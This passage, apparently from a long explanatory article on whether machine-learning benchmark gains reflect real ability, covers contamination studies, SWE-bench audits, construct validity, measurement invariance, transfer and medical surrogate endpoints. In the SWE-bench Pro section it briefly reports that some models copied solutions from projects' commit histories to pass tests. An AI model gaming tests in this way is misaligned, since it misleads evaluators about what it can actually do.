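To check whether the new problems matched GSM8K, the researchers asked people to pick out the one new problem in a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones. Only 14 people took the timed GSM8K test, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference in difficulty.

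The largest drops on the new problems were about 8 percentage points (the first version of the paper reported 13). Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. A score near 80% on a test of this size has a margin of error of a little over 2 points, so the smaller drops may be due to chance. But an 8-point drop could put a model behind one it had beaten by 5 points on GSM8K, if the other model's score didn't drop. Even the affected models had learned to do maths, since Phi-3 still solved more than 68% of the new problems.

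Zhang and colleagues then tested whether leaked problems explained the drops. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they have trained on, so the researchers compared the probability each model gave GSM8K's text with the model's drop on GSM1k. The rank correlation was 0.36, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. One model had a large drop even though it gave the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual reasoning steps, which may have carried information about GSM8K solutions. One family of models had almost no drop, even though its developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training data.

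A lower score on matched new items is therefore good evidence of inflation, but not necessarily of leaked answers. Training on similar problems, or choosing the version of a model that scores best on GSM8K, could also inflate the score. Equal scores do not rule out extra training, because a model trained heavily on every kind of school maths problem would do equally well on both sets.

### Giving every model the same practice

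Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, address this last problem. They don't regard training on the test task as cheating. Developers reasonably use what they know about a task when they choose training data, but the amount of such training varies from model to model and distorts comparisons. Their remedy has three steps:

1. Choose training data that suits the benchmark's task.
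2. Train every model on the same data before the test.
3. Compare the scores afterwards.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared older and newer models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. At first, the newer models seemed to use computing power more efficiently, because they scored higher than older models trained with the same amount. After all the models had received the same practice for the test, this apparent gain disappeared, and both generations followed the same relationship between computing power and accuracy.

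This means that MMLU gave no evidence of better methods at a fixed amount of computing power. The newer models could still have known more than the older ones, since more computing power still produced higher accuracy. Some estimates of algorithmic progress may also count test preparation as better algorithms.

The same practice also changed the evidence for emergence, the apparently sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. Small models had seemed unable to do better than guessing on MMLU, but with practice, accuracy started to rise at a much smaller model size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that most cases of emergence they examined largely vanished in this way.

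The adjustment depends on the training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that training one model on different sets of reasoning problems can lead to substantially different scores, so the choice of set could decide a close comparison. MMLU's own training data focuses on reading comprehension, which makes it a poor match for the test. For a specialised subject such as medicine, experts may have to write suitable training examples. To avoid these difficulties, the paper proposes reinforcement learning that needs no separate training set.

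Someone could also object that training every model on exam-style questions removes a real improvement from the comparison. If a developer's new idea is a better collection of such questions, this training gives rivals much of the benefit. As with scaffolds, the right comparison depends on the claim. Adjusted scores suit a claim about a better architecture or optimizer, while unadjusted scores are more useful to a customer choosing a product.

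### SWE-bench Verified: from a cleaned benchmark to a withdrawn one

All three faults can occur in one benchmark, and the history of SWE-bench Verified shows how hard they are to separate. In each task, a model must fix a bug in an open-source Python project, given the bug report and the project's code. The fix counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. These tests come from the developers' original change to the project, so they sometimes check details that the bug report never mentions.

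OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because many tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one. A serious objection from any of the three was enough to remove a task, and 68.3% of the tasks failed the review. On the final set of 500, the same GPT-4o model scored 33.2% with the best scaffold, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. The new set contained fewer difficult tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect after impossible tasks were removed.

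The best scores then rose to 74.9% and, over the following six months, to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) asks whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. The auditors selected 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

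| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a detail that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for extra features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

One task came from a change that had fixed three bugs. The description covered only one, but the tests covered all three, so models that fixed only the described bug failed.

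The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose tasks that models often failed. The 82 faulty tasks they found make up 16.4% of the 500. Some of the 362 unaudited tasks may also have faults, but probably of a different kind, because an audit of failures tends to find tests that are too strict and miss tests that accept wrong answers. The earlier quality check, a review by three developers, had not screened out any of the 82.

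OpenAI then looked for leaked answers, after noticing that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible from their descriptions. In one task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included a note that the parameter might have been added in a later version of the software.

For a broader check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns about each task, changing its approach as it went. Another model judged how much each response revealed, and a further check looked for cases where GPT-5 had itself revealed the answer. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks or fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited both a bug report and its fix from the task's identifier alone.

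This shows that the models had seen some of the solutions, but OpenAI doesn't report how often. OpenAI concludes that higher scores now "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark at training time", but its published examples can't prove a claim that broad. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have had a competitive motive, because a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. But OpenAI's own model also recited solutions, and anyone can inspect the faulty tests that OpenAI gives as examples. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

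### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation about five months later, after auditing the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published by OpenAI in July 2026, describes the audit. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed in parallel. The agents' review, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200 tasks as broken (27.4%), and the engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

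The tasks this audit counted as broken include solvable ones whose tests were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the agents' review. A separate audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, which is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure for faults of every kind.

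A score of 80.3% corresponds to about 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so the best model must have passed at least 105 tasks that they considered broken. By the agents' count, the minimum is 56. Lenient tests can't explain all of these passes on either count (about 69 and 30 tasks). In the other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement, the solution may have leaked, or the reviewers may have been too harsh.

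### How much of the rise survives

On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o's 33.2% corresponds to 166 tasks and the later model's 80.9% to about 404. In the worst case, the later model passed all 82 faulty tasks and GPT-4o passed none. The later model would then still have solved about 77% of the other 418 tasks, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. The faults that the audit found can therefore account for only a small part of the rise since 2024.

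The last six points are much weaker evidence of progress. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% amounts to about 30 tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Earlier models may have solved some of these, but OpenAI doesn't say how many. The late gain may therefore be real, but the scores aren't enough to confirm it.

Estimating the effect of leaks is harder. *BenchChecker* reports that the success rates of the ten best submissions on SWE-bench Verified fell by up to 11.8% without the tasks it classified as contaminated. The same proportional drop would reduce a score of 80.9% to about 71%. On tasks that would take a developer one to four hours, the drop exceeded 20% for all ten submissions, which suggests memorization helps more on harder tasks. But the benchmark has only 45 tasks of more than an hour, so this finding is based on a few tasks per submission.

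Chen and colleagues tried to remove the clues that a model might remember. Besides rewording the bug report, they renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part around the bug without changing what that part did. The tests confirmed that the bug remained and that everything else still worked. The table shows the combined effect of all these changes.

| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks |
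|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leaks | 56.7% | 42.3% |

GPT-5.4-mini scored 2.2 points higher than GPT-5.1 on the original tasks and 0.6 points lower on the disguised ones. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but the reversal shows how a modest gain might depend on a model's familiarity with the code.

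The disguise may also have made the tasks harder. In Chen and colleagues' example, a class called `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, a name that would mislead a human newcomer too. To test this, they disguised 110 tasks that people had created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% with or without the disguise, which supports their view that the drop on SWE-bench Verified came from lost familiarity. But 17.27% is only 19 tasks, and a proportional drop as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five of them. The test is too small to rule out a drop of that size with any confidence.

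Most of the rise since 2024 appears to be real. DeepSeek-v4-Flash solved twice as large a share of the disguised tasks as GPT-4o had solved of the originals, though the two models used different scaffolds. Disguising a task doesn't remove everything a model might remember about it, so this comparison doesn't measure ability exactly.

For SWE-bench Pro, the same worst-case calculation with the engineers' count gives a rise from about 35% to 70% on the sound tasks. OpenAI had also found fewer and less serious leaks there than in SWE-bench Verified. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past changes). Those models didn't need to remember the answers, and the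 calculation above does not remove such passes. Neither benchmark measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the fixes.

### Private, dated and renewed items

Evaluators can reduce leaks by controlling who sees the items and for how long, but each approach makes scores harder to compare over time.

| Approach | Protection | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the items private | Copies don't spread across the web | Outsiders can't check the marking or repeat an old result |
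| Use items dated after training | The models can't have trained on those items | Newer models need newer items, so old scores don't carry over |
| Renew the items regularly | A leak affects one batch at a time | Batches may differ in difficulty, and small batches give noisy scores |
| Disguise old items | Some memorised clues stop working | The disguise may change the difficulty |

Private test sets are also not completely private. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send the GSM1k problems to the companies that ran them and trust those companies not to train on them. The researchers planned to publish the set by the end of 2025, and kept a few extra problems back in case the main set leaked. Private items can still have faulty marking, and fewer people can spot it.

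Small batches of new tasks can leave a large margin of error. If the methods disagreed as often as in the invented example, 110 new tasks would give a margin of about 7 points, far too wide to confirm a 3-point gain. Evaluators could combine several batches, but only if all the tasks are newer than both models.

A rise from 70% on last year's batch to 73% on this year's may only mean that the new batch is easier. Running the old model on the new batch solves this problem if that model is still available. Otherwise, evaluators can include some of the same private items in consecutive batches and use them to estimate the change in difficulty. This works only if those items stay secret and there are enough of them to measure the change precisely.

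Faulty marking is easier to repair, because evaluators can remove the bad items and recalculate every old score on the rest, provided they have the results for each task and a list of the faulty ones. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard score should come with such audit results and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. He notes that OpenAI published the findings of both audits but not its labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't make the correction.

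## Checking that the benchmark measures the ability it names

Suppose the developers of the invented benchmark call it a test of reasoning. A fresh test set confirms the 3-point gain, and an audit finds no leaked answers or faulty items. The new method probably solves more items of this kind. But the items also require factual knowledge, careful reading and an answer in the right format, and getting better at any of these would raise the score even if reasoning stayed the same.

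### Validating an interpretation instead of a test

Psychologists have long had the same difficulty, because nobody can directly observe traits such as intelligence or anxiety. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the committee's four types of validity. For predictive and concurrent validity, researchers compare test scores with a criterion, an independent measure of what they want to know. For content validity, they show that the items fairly represent a known body of material. Construct validity applies to abilities like reasoning, which have no accepted criterion and no complete list of material.

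In such cases, Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to write down a theory of how the construct relates to other constructs and to things they can observe, and then to test its predictions. They called this theory a nomological network, or "lawful network" in Trochim's *The Nomological Network*. A theory of reasoning might predict that a model's accuracy falls as problems require more steps but doesn't change when the people in the problems are renamed. If renaming them lowered the accuracy, either the score would be a poor measure of reasoning or the theory would be wrong. On this view, researchers validate an inference from a score, not the test itself, so scores on the same maths problems can support a claim about arithmetic without supporting one about intelligence.

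In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that a test's scores should agree with other tests of the same construct (convergent evidence) and agree less with tests of different constructs (discriminant evidence). Since two tests can agree merely because they share a format, Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring several traits by several methods. Machine learning researchers could test many models on reasoning and factual knowledge, measuring each ability with both multiple-choice questions and written answers. If the two reasoning tests correlated at 0.5 and the two multiple-choice tests correlated at 0.8, the multiple-choice reasoning score would seem to depend more on the format than on reasoning.

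Samuel Messick later treated all such evidence as part of a single judgement about what a score means and what follows from using it. Freiesleben and Zezulka take two faults from this tradition. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct. ImageNet is an example if one accepts the common view that its photographs are too stereotypical and simple. Shirali and Hardt offer a formal explanation for this view in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*. Construct irrelevance means that something other than the construct affects the score, as when a model solves a maths problem but loses the mark because of its formatting. Irrelevant factors are hard to notice when they raise scores instead.

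Michael Kane's approach is to list every step from the score to the conclusion and give evidence for each. He compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, because one failed span can make the whole bridge useless. In the invented example, the steps lead from 365 correct answers to higher accuracy on similar items, then to higher scores on other reasoning tests, and then to better reasoning. Researchers should concentrate on the weakest step. Once a fresh test set has confirmed the gain, that is usually the step from these items to other reasoning tests.

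Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow their field's own advice to quantify validity with nomological networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Machine learning researchers can borrow psychology's methods, but they shouldn't assume that an established psychological test meets these standards.

### Why a gain needs more than a valid test

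A test can be valid for comparing people of the same generation but not for comparing different generations. IQ scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, a pattern known as the Flynn effect. Psychologists have debated whether people became more intelligent or whether something else, such as more practice with similar puzzles, made the tests easier for them.

To attribute the gains to ability, researchers need measurement invariance. At a minimum, this means that equal ability gives equal expected scores in every group or period:

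$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \theta, g] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid \theta],$$

where $X$ is the score, $\theta$ is the ability and $g$ is the group or period. The full definition requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same, not only the average.

Researchers can check for invariance because most intelligence tests have several subtests. In the simplest model, the score on subtest $j$ is

$$X_j = \tau_j + \lambda_j\theta + \varepsilon_j,$$

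where $\tau_j$ reflects how easy the subtest is, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly it depends on the ability, and $\varepsilon_j$ is everything else. If only the average ability has changed, by $\Delta$, subtest $j$ should rise by $\lambda_j\Delta$. With $\lambda$ values of 1 and 0.5, a rise of 6 points on one subtest should come with a rise of 3 on the other. If the other subtest rises by 8 points, then the ability alone can't explain the gains.

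Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, examined five intelligence tests and found that measurement invariance did not hold across generations. The score gains therefore cannot be read simply as increases in the abilities the tests are meant to measure, although those abilities may also have risen.

The same can happen in the invented example. Suppose that 100 of the 500 items use an unusual table layout, and the new method's training included many such tables. The new method solves 85 of these items and the old method solves 70, while both solve 280 of the other 400. The layout then accounts for the entire gain, from 350 to 365 items solved. Better general reasoning should have raised accuracy on both kinds of item. Researchers who had singled out the table items in advance could detect this pattern quite easily, because the 15-point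 gain there would have a margin of error of about 10 points if 27 of the 75 disagreements were on those items.

The developers should claim that the method is better at reading tables, not that it is better at reasoning. Reading tables is still a real skill, and for some users it may be exactly the skill that matters.

Something similar may have happened with ImageNet. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new human labels and compared models' accuracy on the old and new labels. The two accuracies had a strong linear relationship among the weaker half of the models. The relationship weakened among later models, several of which matched the new labels better than ImageNet's original labels did. When such a model gives an answer that ImageNet marks as wrong, the answer may well be right, so a further gain in accuracy on the original labels is weaker evidence of better vision than it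 was for earlier models. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the gains between models also shrank when the labels allowed several correct answers per image.

### Conditions for five kinds of inference

Freiesleben and Zezulka turn Kane's approach into a set of conditions for machine learning benchmarks. They write an inference as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where $M$ is the measured scores, $A$ is the additional assumptions and $I$ is the conclusion. They then divide broad conclusions into smaller inferences and give conditions that would be enough to support each one.

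| Inference | What researchers conclude | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The result would hold for new items from the same source | The test data are independent of the model, come from one source and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | The result would hold on other relevant benchmarks | Results are similar across related problems and data, and informative about other metrics |
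| Conceptualization | The result would hold for the task itself, such as image classification | The problem, the data and the metric properly represent the task |
| Predictability | No model could do much better | The models are varied, the dataset is large enough and it contains the relevant features |
| Decision | People should use the result in a certain way | The decision rule reflects what users value, is fair and does no wider harm |

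Freiesleben and Zezulka use ImageNet to ask whether progress on one benchmark was progress on image classification. They conclude that accuracy figures do not extrapolate well, as the new ImageNet test sets showed, but that model rankings do. In a study by Kornblith and colleagues, for example, 16 models kept nearly the same order on other image datasets. There is also some support for treating ImageNet as a measure of image classification, because it covers a wide range of classes. But about 20% of its images have several plausible labels, and the organisers added 90 dog breeds to make the contest harder. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore limit their conclusion to rankings.

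Rankings matter much less in their second case, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. Researchers had interviewed more than 4,200 American families six times over 15 years, and participants submitted 160 models to predict outcomes for the children and their households at age 15. On a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the average and 1 means perfect, the best models scored only 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a lay-off. When researchers resampled the test data, the winning model for school grades changed more than half the time. This hardly affects the main result, which is that all the models predicted poorly.

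Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that predictions from the data typically available are likely to be poor, especially for young and marginalised people. Some social scientists may want to draw the broader conclusion that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, but the data covered few families compared with the 12,942 recorded features and may lack important facts about their lives. In another study, predictions of hourly wages in middle age scored 0.53 on the same scale.

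An earlier version of their paper also considered WeatherBench, a weather forecasting benchmark. Its scores support claims about forecasting accuracy, but they are not enough to choose a model for planning electricity supply. For instance, planners need estimates of uncertainty, and the standard evaluation mostly scores single predictions. Users can add their own metrics to WeatherBench, which could fix part of this problem.

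Freiesleben and Zezulka say that researchers who claim a language model has an ability such as moral judgement or legal reasoning also need a theory of that ability and its relation to other abilities, as well as data on the behaviour that the theory links to it. They warn against simply giving models the tests designed for humans. A question that requires reasoning from a person might require only recall from a model, so the same score could mean something different.

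### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues checked how often the developers of language model benchmarks provide evidence of this kind. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model reduced these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

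The reviewers recorded how each paper defined the ability, chose tasks, scored answers and justified its claims:

| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | 78.2% |
| Use exact matching for at least some answers | 81.3% |
| Present evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compare it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

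Of the papers that gave definitions, 47.8% used one that is open to dispute. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues also describe how using questions from a convenient source can limit what can be inferred from a score. An exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it may not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

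These figures describe what papers report, and a benchmark can be valid even if its developers never argued that it was. The counts also depend a good deal on the reviewers' judgement. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed a sample of 46, they agreed only moderately (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review left out company benchmarks that never went through peer review at these conferences. The review is therefore better evidence that developers often omit an argument for validity than that about half of all benchmarks are invalid.

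Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to developers:

1. Define the ability and its parts.
2. Limit the influence of other abilities, such as following a required format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Check for contamination and keep some items private.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistical tests.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
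8. Justify the benchmark as a measure of the ability.

Bean and colleagues apply their criteria to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its developers stated what it covers and noticed that arithmetic mistakes could hide good reasoning, so they gave their model a calculator. But the problems also depend on reading comprehension, and the developers did not measure how much. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but ask for a clearer argument from anyone who uses it to make claims about logical reasoning.

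### The case against "general" benchmarks

Raji and colleagues argue that better documentation would not be enough when a benchmark is supposed to measure something as broad as language understanding. They object partly to how developers choose the tasks. For GLUE, a well-known language benchmark, the developers collected 30 proposals by informally surveying colleagues, then filtered them largely by practical criteria, such as licensing and whether current models still had room to improve. The final set did not systematically cover the skills that linguists would expect, and it had no test of pragmatics, the way context affects meaning.

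Every dataset also comes from a particular place and time. About 45% of the images in one version of ImageNet came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India. A collection built from Hindi searches would contain very different pictures of weddings and spices. Raji and colleagues do not think adding more images or tasks would solve the problem, because a larger collection would still be finite and specific.

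Averaging accuracy across datasets makes the score harder to interpret. Raji and colleagues quote Kiri Wagstaff's comparison of two classic datasets, in which 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises, but 99% may be too low for deciding which mushrooms to eat. An average over both hides this difference. Raji and colleagues prefer benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. For broader questions, they suggest other methods, including systematic test suites, deliberately difficult examples and error analysis.

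Pollsters can describe a whole country from a sample of a thousand people because they know which population they are sampling, so a benchmark's finite size does not by itself rule out a general claim. The stronger part of the argument is that nobody has a comparable list of everything that language understanding involves, so developers cannot show that their tasks are a fair sample of it. This leaves a claim about general ability unsupported, but a gain on an arbitrary set of tasks may still carry over to other tasks, and researchers can test directly whether it does.

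### How far do gains transfer?

*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) tested whether the choice of ImageNet much affected which ideas looked good. Earlier studies had usually kept the same classes, image source or trained models, so their stable rankings might have depended on what the datasets shared. The ImageNot dataset has 1,000 new classes, deliberately chosen to be unrelated to one another, with 1,000 images each. Software selected the images from a huge web collection by comparing their captions with class definitions, and no human checked the labels. A classifier identified which of the two datasets an image came from with 97% accuracy.

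They then took nine well-known architectures, ranging from AlexNet to recent designs, and trained them from scratch on ImageNot. Because they already knew the ImageNet ranking, they could have kept tuning until the same ranking appeared on ImageNot. To prevent this, they fixed the number of tuning runs per model in advance. They widened the search only if some model failed to train, and then they widened it for every model.

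The nine models ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower on ImageNot, where AlexNet scored about 40%, compared with 57% on ImageNet, and the best model scored about 60%, compared with 85%. But the best model's accuracy was about 1.5 times AlexNet's on both datasets. When the nine models' improvements relative to AlexNet on one dataset are plotted against those on the other, the points lie close to a straight line with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

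If the invented gain transferred in the same way, the new method's score on another test would be 73/70, or about 1.04, times the old method's. If the old method scored 50%, the new one would score about 52%. The nine architectures are a weak basis for that prediction, though, because Salaudeen and Hardt chose them as milestones and most of their improvements were much larger than 3 points. Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge that random variation can make models with similar accuracy hard to tell apart.

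ImageNot is good evidence that progress on ImageNet didn't depend on its particular classes or careful labels. It doesn't show that either benchmark measures visual understanding, since both test whether a model can name the subject of a picture from the web. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their result about rankings to the use of scores as measures of capability.

Transfer was weaker when researchers moved away from web images. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, trained 19 ImageNet models further on six datasets that people had collected for practical purposes. Among the models with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet, 10 extra points there corresponded to these changes on the practical tasks:

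| Task | Change, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Classifying proteins in cells | 2.9 points |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 points |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 points |
| Identifying diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 points |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 points |
| Classifying land in satellite images | 0.0 points |

A gain can also disappear because a task leaves no room for improvement. This may explain the result for satellite images, on which most models already scored above 98%. It does not explain the result for eye disease, where better ImageNet architectures stopped helping while higher scores were still possible. Fang and colleagues could raise scores by varying the training images more, and the best entry in that contest scored 0.936, compared with 0.896 for the best models they submitted.

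The two studies are compatible. Salaudeen and Hardt trained each architecture from scratch on about a million web images, while Fang and colleagues adapted existing models using fewer than 50,000 images per task. Together they suggest that gains on a web-image benchmark usually transfer to other web-image benchmarks, and that researchers need separate evidence for medical or scientific images.

### What a common factor shows

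Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on many others. Researchers can summarise this pattern with a single number for each model, called a common factor:

$$X_{mb} = \lambda_b F_m + \varepsilon_{mb},$$

where $X_{mb}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ relative to the average, $F_m$ is the model's value on the factor, $\lambda_b$ is how strongly the benchmark reflects it, and $\varepsilon_{mb}$ is the rest. Ho, Denain and colleagues relied on a similar idea when they placed models on one capability scale to estimate algorithmic progress.

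A strong common factor is useful for predicting how a model will do on a benchmark it hasn't taken. It is tempting to call the factor general intelligence, but separate abilities can produce the same pattern if they share a cause. Suppose that reasoning and knowledge each depend on the computing power used in training, plus an independent part. If computing power contributes a variance of 9 to each ability and the independent parts contribute 1, the correlation between reasoning and knowledge is

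$$\frac{9}{9+1} = 0.9.$$

Among models trained with the same computing power, reasoning and knowledge would be uncorrelated. A method that improves reasoning without using more computing power would therefore not improve knowledge, despite the strong common factor.

Benchmark scores may also correlate for reasons other than computing power. Developers may prepare their models for the same popular benchmarks, and many tests reward the ability to follow instructions or answer multiple-choice questions. Large collections of models also include many adapted from the same few originals, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. In a similar debate about human intelligence, some psychologists have proposed that separate abilities strengthen one another as people develop, which would make test scores correlate without any single underlying ability.

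*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether one scale is enough. It used results from 102 language models to estimate how difficult each item in six benchmarks was and how well the item separated strong models from weak ones. A separate scale for each benchmark worked better than one scale for all six, but it also worked better than scales with several dimensions, so the result does not settle how many abilities the benchmarks measure.

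Hofmann and colleagues also tested validity by using each model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark for the same ability. With only ten items per benchmark, their method's predictions were off by about 10 places on average, compared with 20 for an earlier way of choosing items. This is convergent evidence, but a measure that mostly reflected a model's size might pass the same test. Discriminant evidence would require showing that the predictions are less accurate between benchmarks for different abilities.

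The logic of measurement invariance gives a more direct check on a single gain. If a rise in the common factor usually adds 3 points on the invented benchmark, 4 on a second and 2 on a third, a method that gains 3, 0 and 0 points has probably improved something specific to the first. Gains of roughly 3, 4 and 2 points are more likely to reflect a general improvement, though broader test preparation could also produce them.

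### Testing rival explanations

To check a claim about a named ability, researchers can define the ability, list the other explanations for a higher score, and then choose tests whose results would depend on which explanation is correct.

In the invented example, the developers could define reasoning as combining given facts and rules over several steps to reach a conclusion. This definition excludes remembering the facts. Three rival explanations are that the new method knows more facts, formats its answers better, or has practised this type of question. The developers could then run both methods on three further tests:

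| Explanation of the 3-point gain | Same items, with the necessary facts supplied | Same answers, marked without regard to format | New puzzles with invented rules and flexible marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning | Gain remains | Gain remains | New method does better |
| More factual knowledge | Gain shrinks | Gain remains | No difference |
| Better formatting | Gain remains | Gain shrinks | No difference |
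| Practice on this type of question | Gain remains | Gain remains | No difference |

The puzzles are the best single test of the claim about reasoning, and the other two tests help explain a failure on them. Adding ordinary reasoning benchmarks that share the same format and require the same facts would be less informative, because all four explanations predict a gain on them.

The developers should write down these predictions before they see any results. They also need enough items to tell a gain from no difference. Five hundred items would be too few, as in the original comparison, because a measured difference of zero would not rule out a true gain of 3 points.

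Several explanations may each account for part of the gain. If supplying the facts reduced the gain from 3 points to 1, most of it would seem to come from knowledge, and only the remaining point could support a claim about reasoning. A test of 500 items is far too small to confirm a one-point gain.

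## Checking that a higher score predicts a better outcome

Suppose the further tests favour the new method in the invented example, and its developers can fairly say that it reasons better. A company that uses it to answer customers' questions still doesn't know whether more customers will get their problems solved. An experiment on real customers is slow and expensive, so the company may rely on the benchmark gain instead. The gain would then be what medical researchers call a surrogate, a quick or cheap measure used in place of the outcome that matters. Medical researchers have relied on surrogates for decades, and some of the resulting mistakes have killed patients.

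### Drugs that improved the surrogate and raised deaths

People with irregular beats in the lower chambers of the heart have almost four times the usual risk of dying from cardiac complications. Three drugs suppressed these beats, and the FDA approved them for the most serious cases. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had tested whether they prevented deaths.

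The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether three drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats also reduce deaths among people who have survived a heart attack. It randomly assigned only patients whose irregular beats had already been suppressed by one of the drugs, so treatment was almost certain to improve this surrogate measure. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Later results showed that the third drug also raised the risk of death.

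*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) uses CAST as its classic example and gives four reasons a surrogate can fail. Each reason has a plausible parallel in the customer support example.

| Why the surrogate fails | Possible parallel for a benchmark |
|---|---|
| It accompanies the disease but isn't part of what causes the outcome | Stronger models recall more exam facts, but customers never need those facts |
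| The treatment changes the surrogate but leaves other causes of the outcome alone | More answers are correct, but most customers fail because they can't follow the instructions |
| The treatment works by a route that the surrogate misses | The new method explains its answers better, but the benchmark marks only the final answer |
| The treatment has other effects, unrelated to the disease | The new method is slower, and customers give up waiting |

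The third reason can make a surrogate understate a benefit. Fleming and DeMets considered the last reason the most important, because researchers usually don't anticipate such effects. They described an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, as intended, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial of one drug, simvastatin, cholesterol fell by 25% and total mortality by 30%. Lower cholesterol therefore correctly predicted lower mortality for simvastatin, but not for the treatments in the earlier analysis taken together.

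Regulators still accept surrogates when waiting for the real outcome would take too long. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) reports that many drugs given accelerated FDA approval on this basis fail to reach full approval after trials with real clinical outcomes.

### Prentice's criteria and the surrogate paradox

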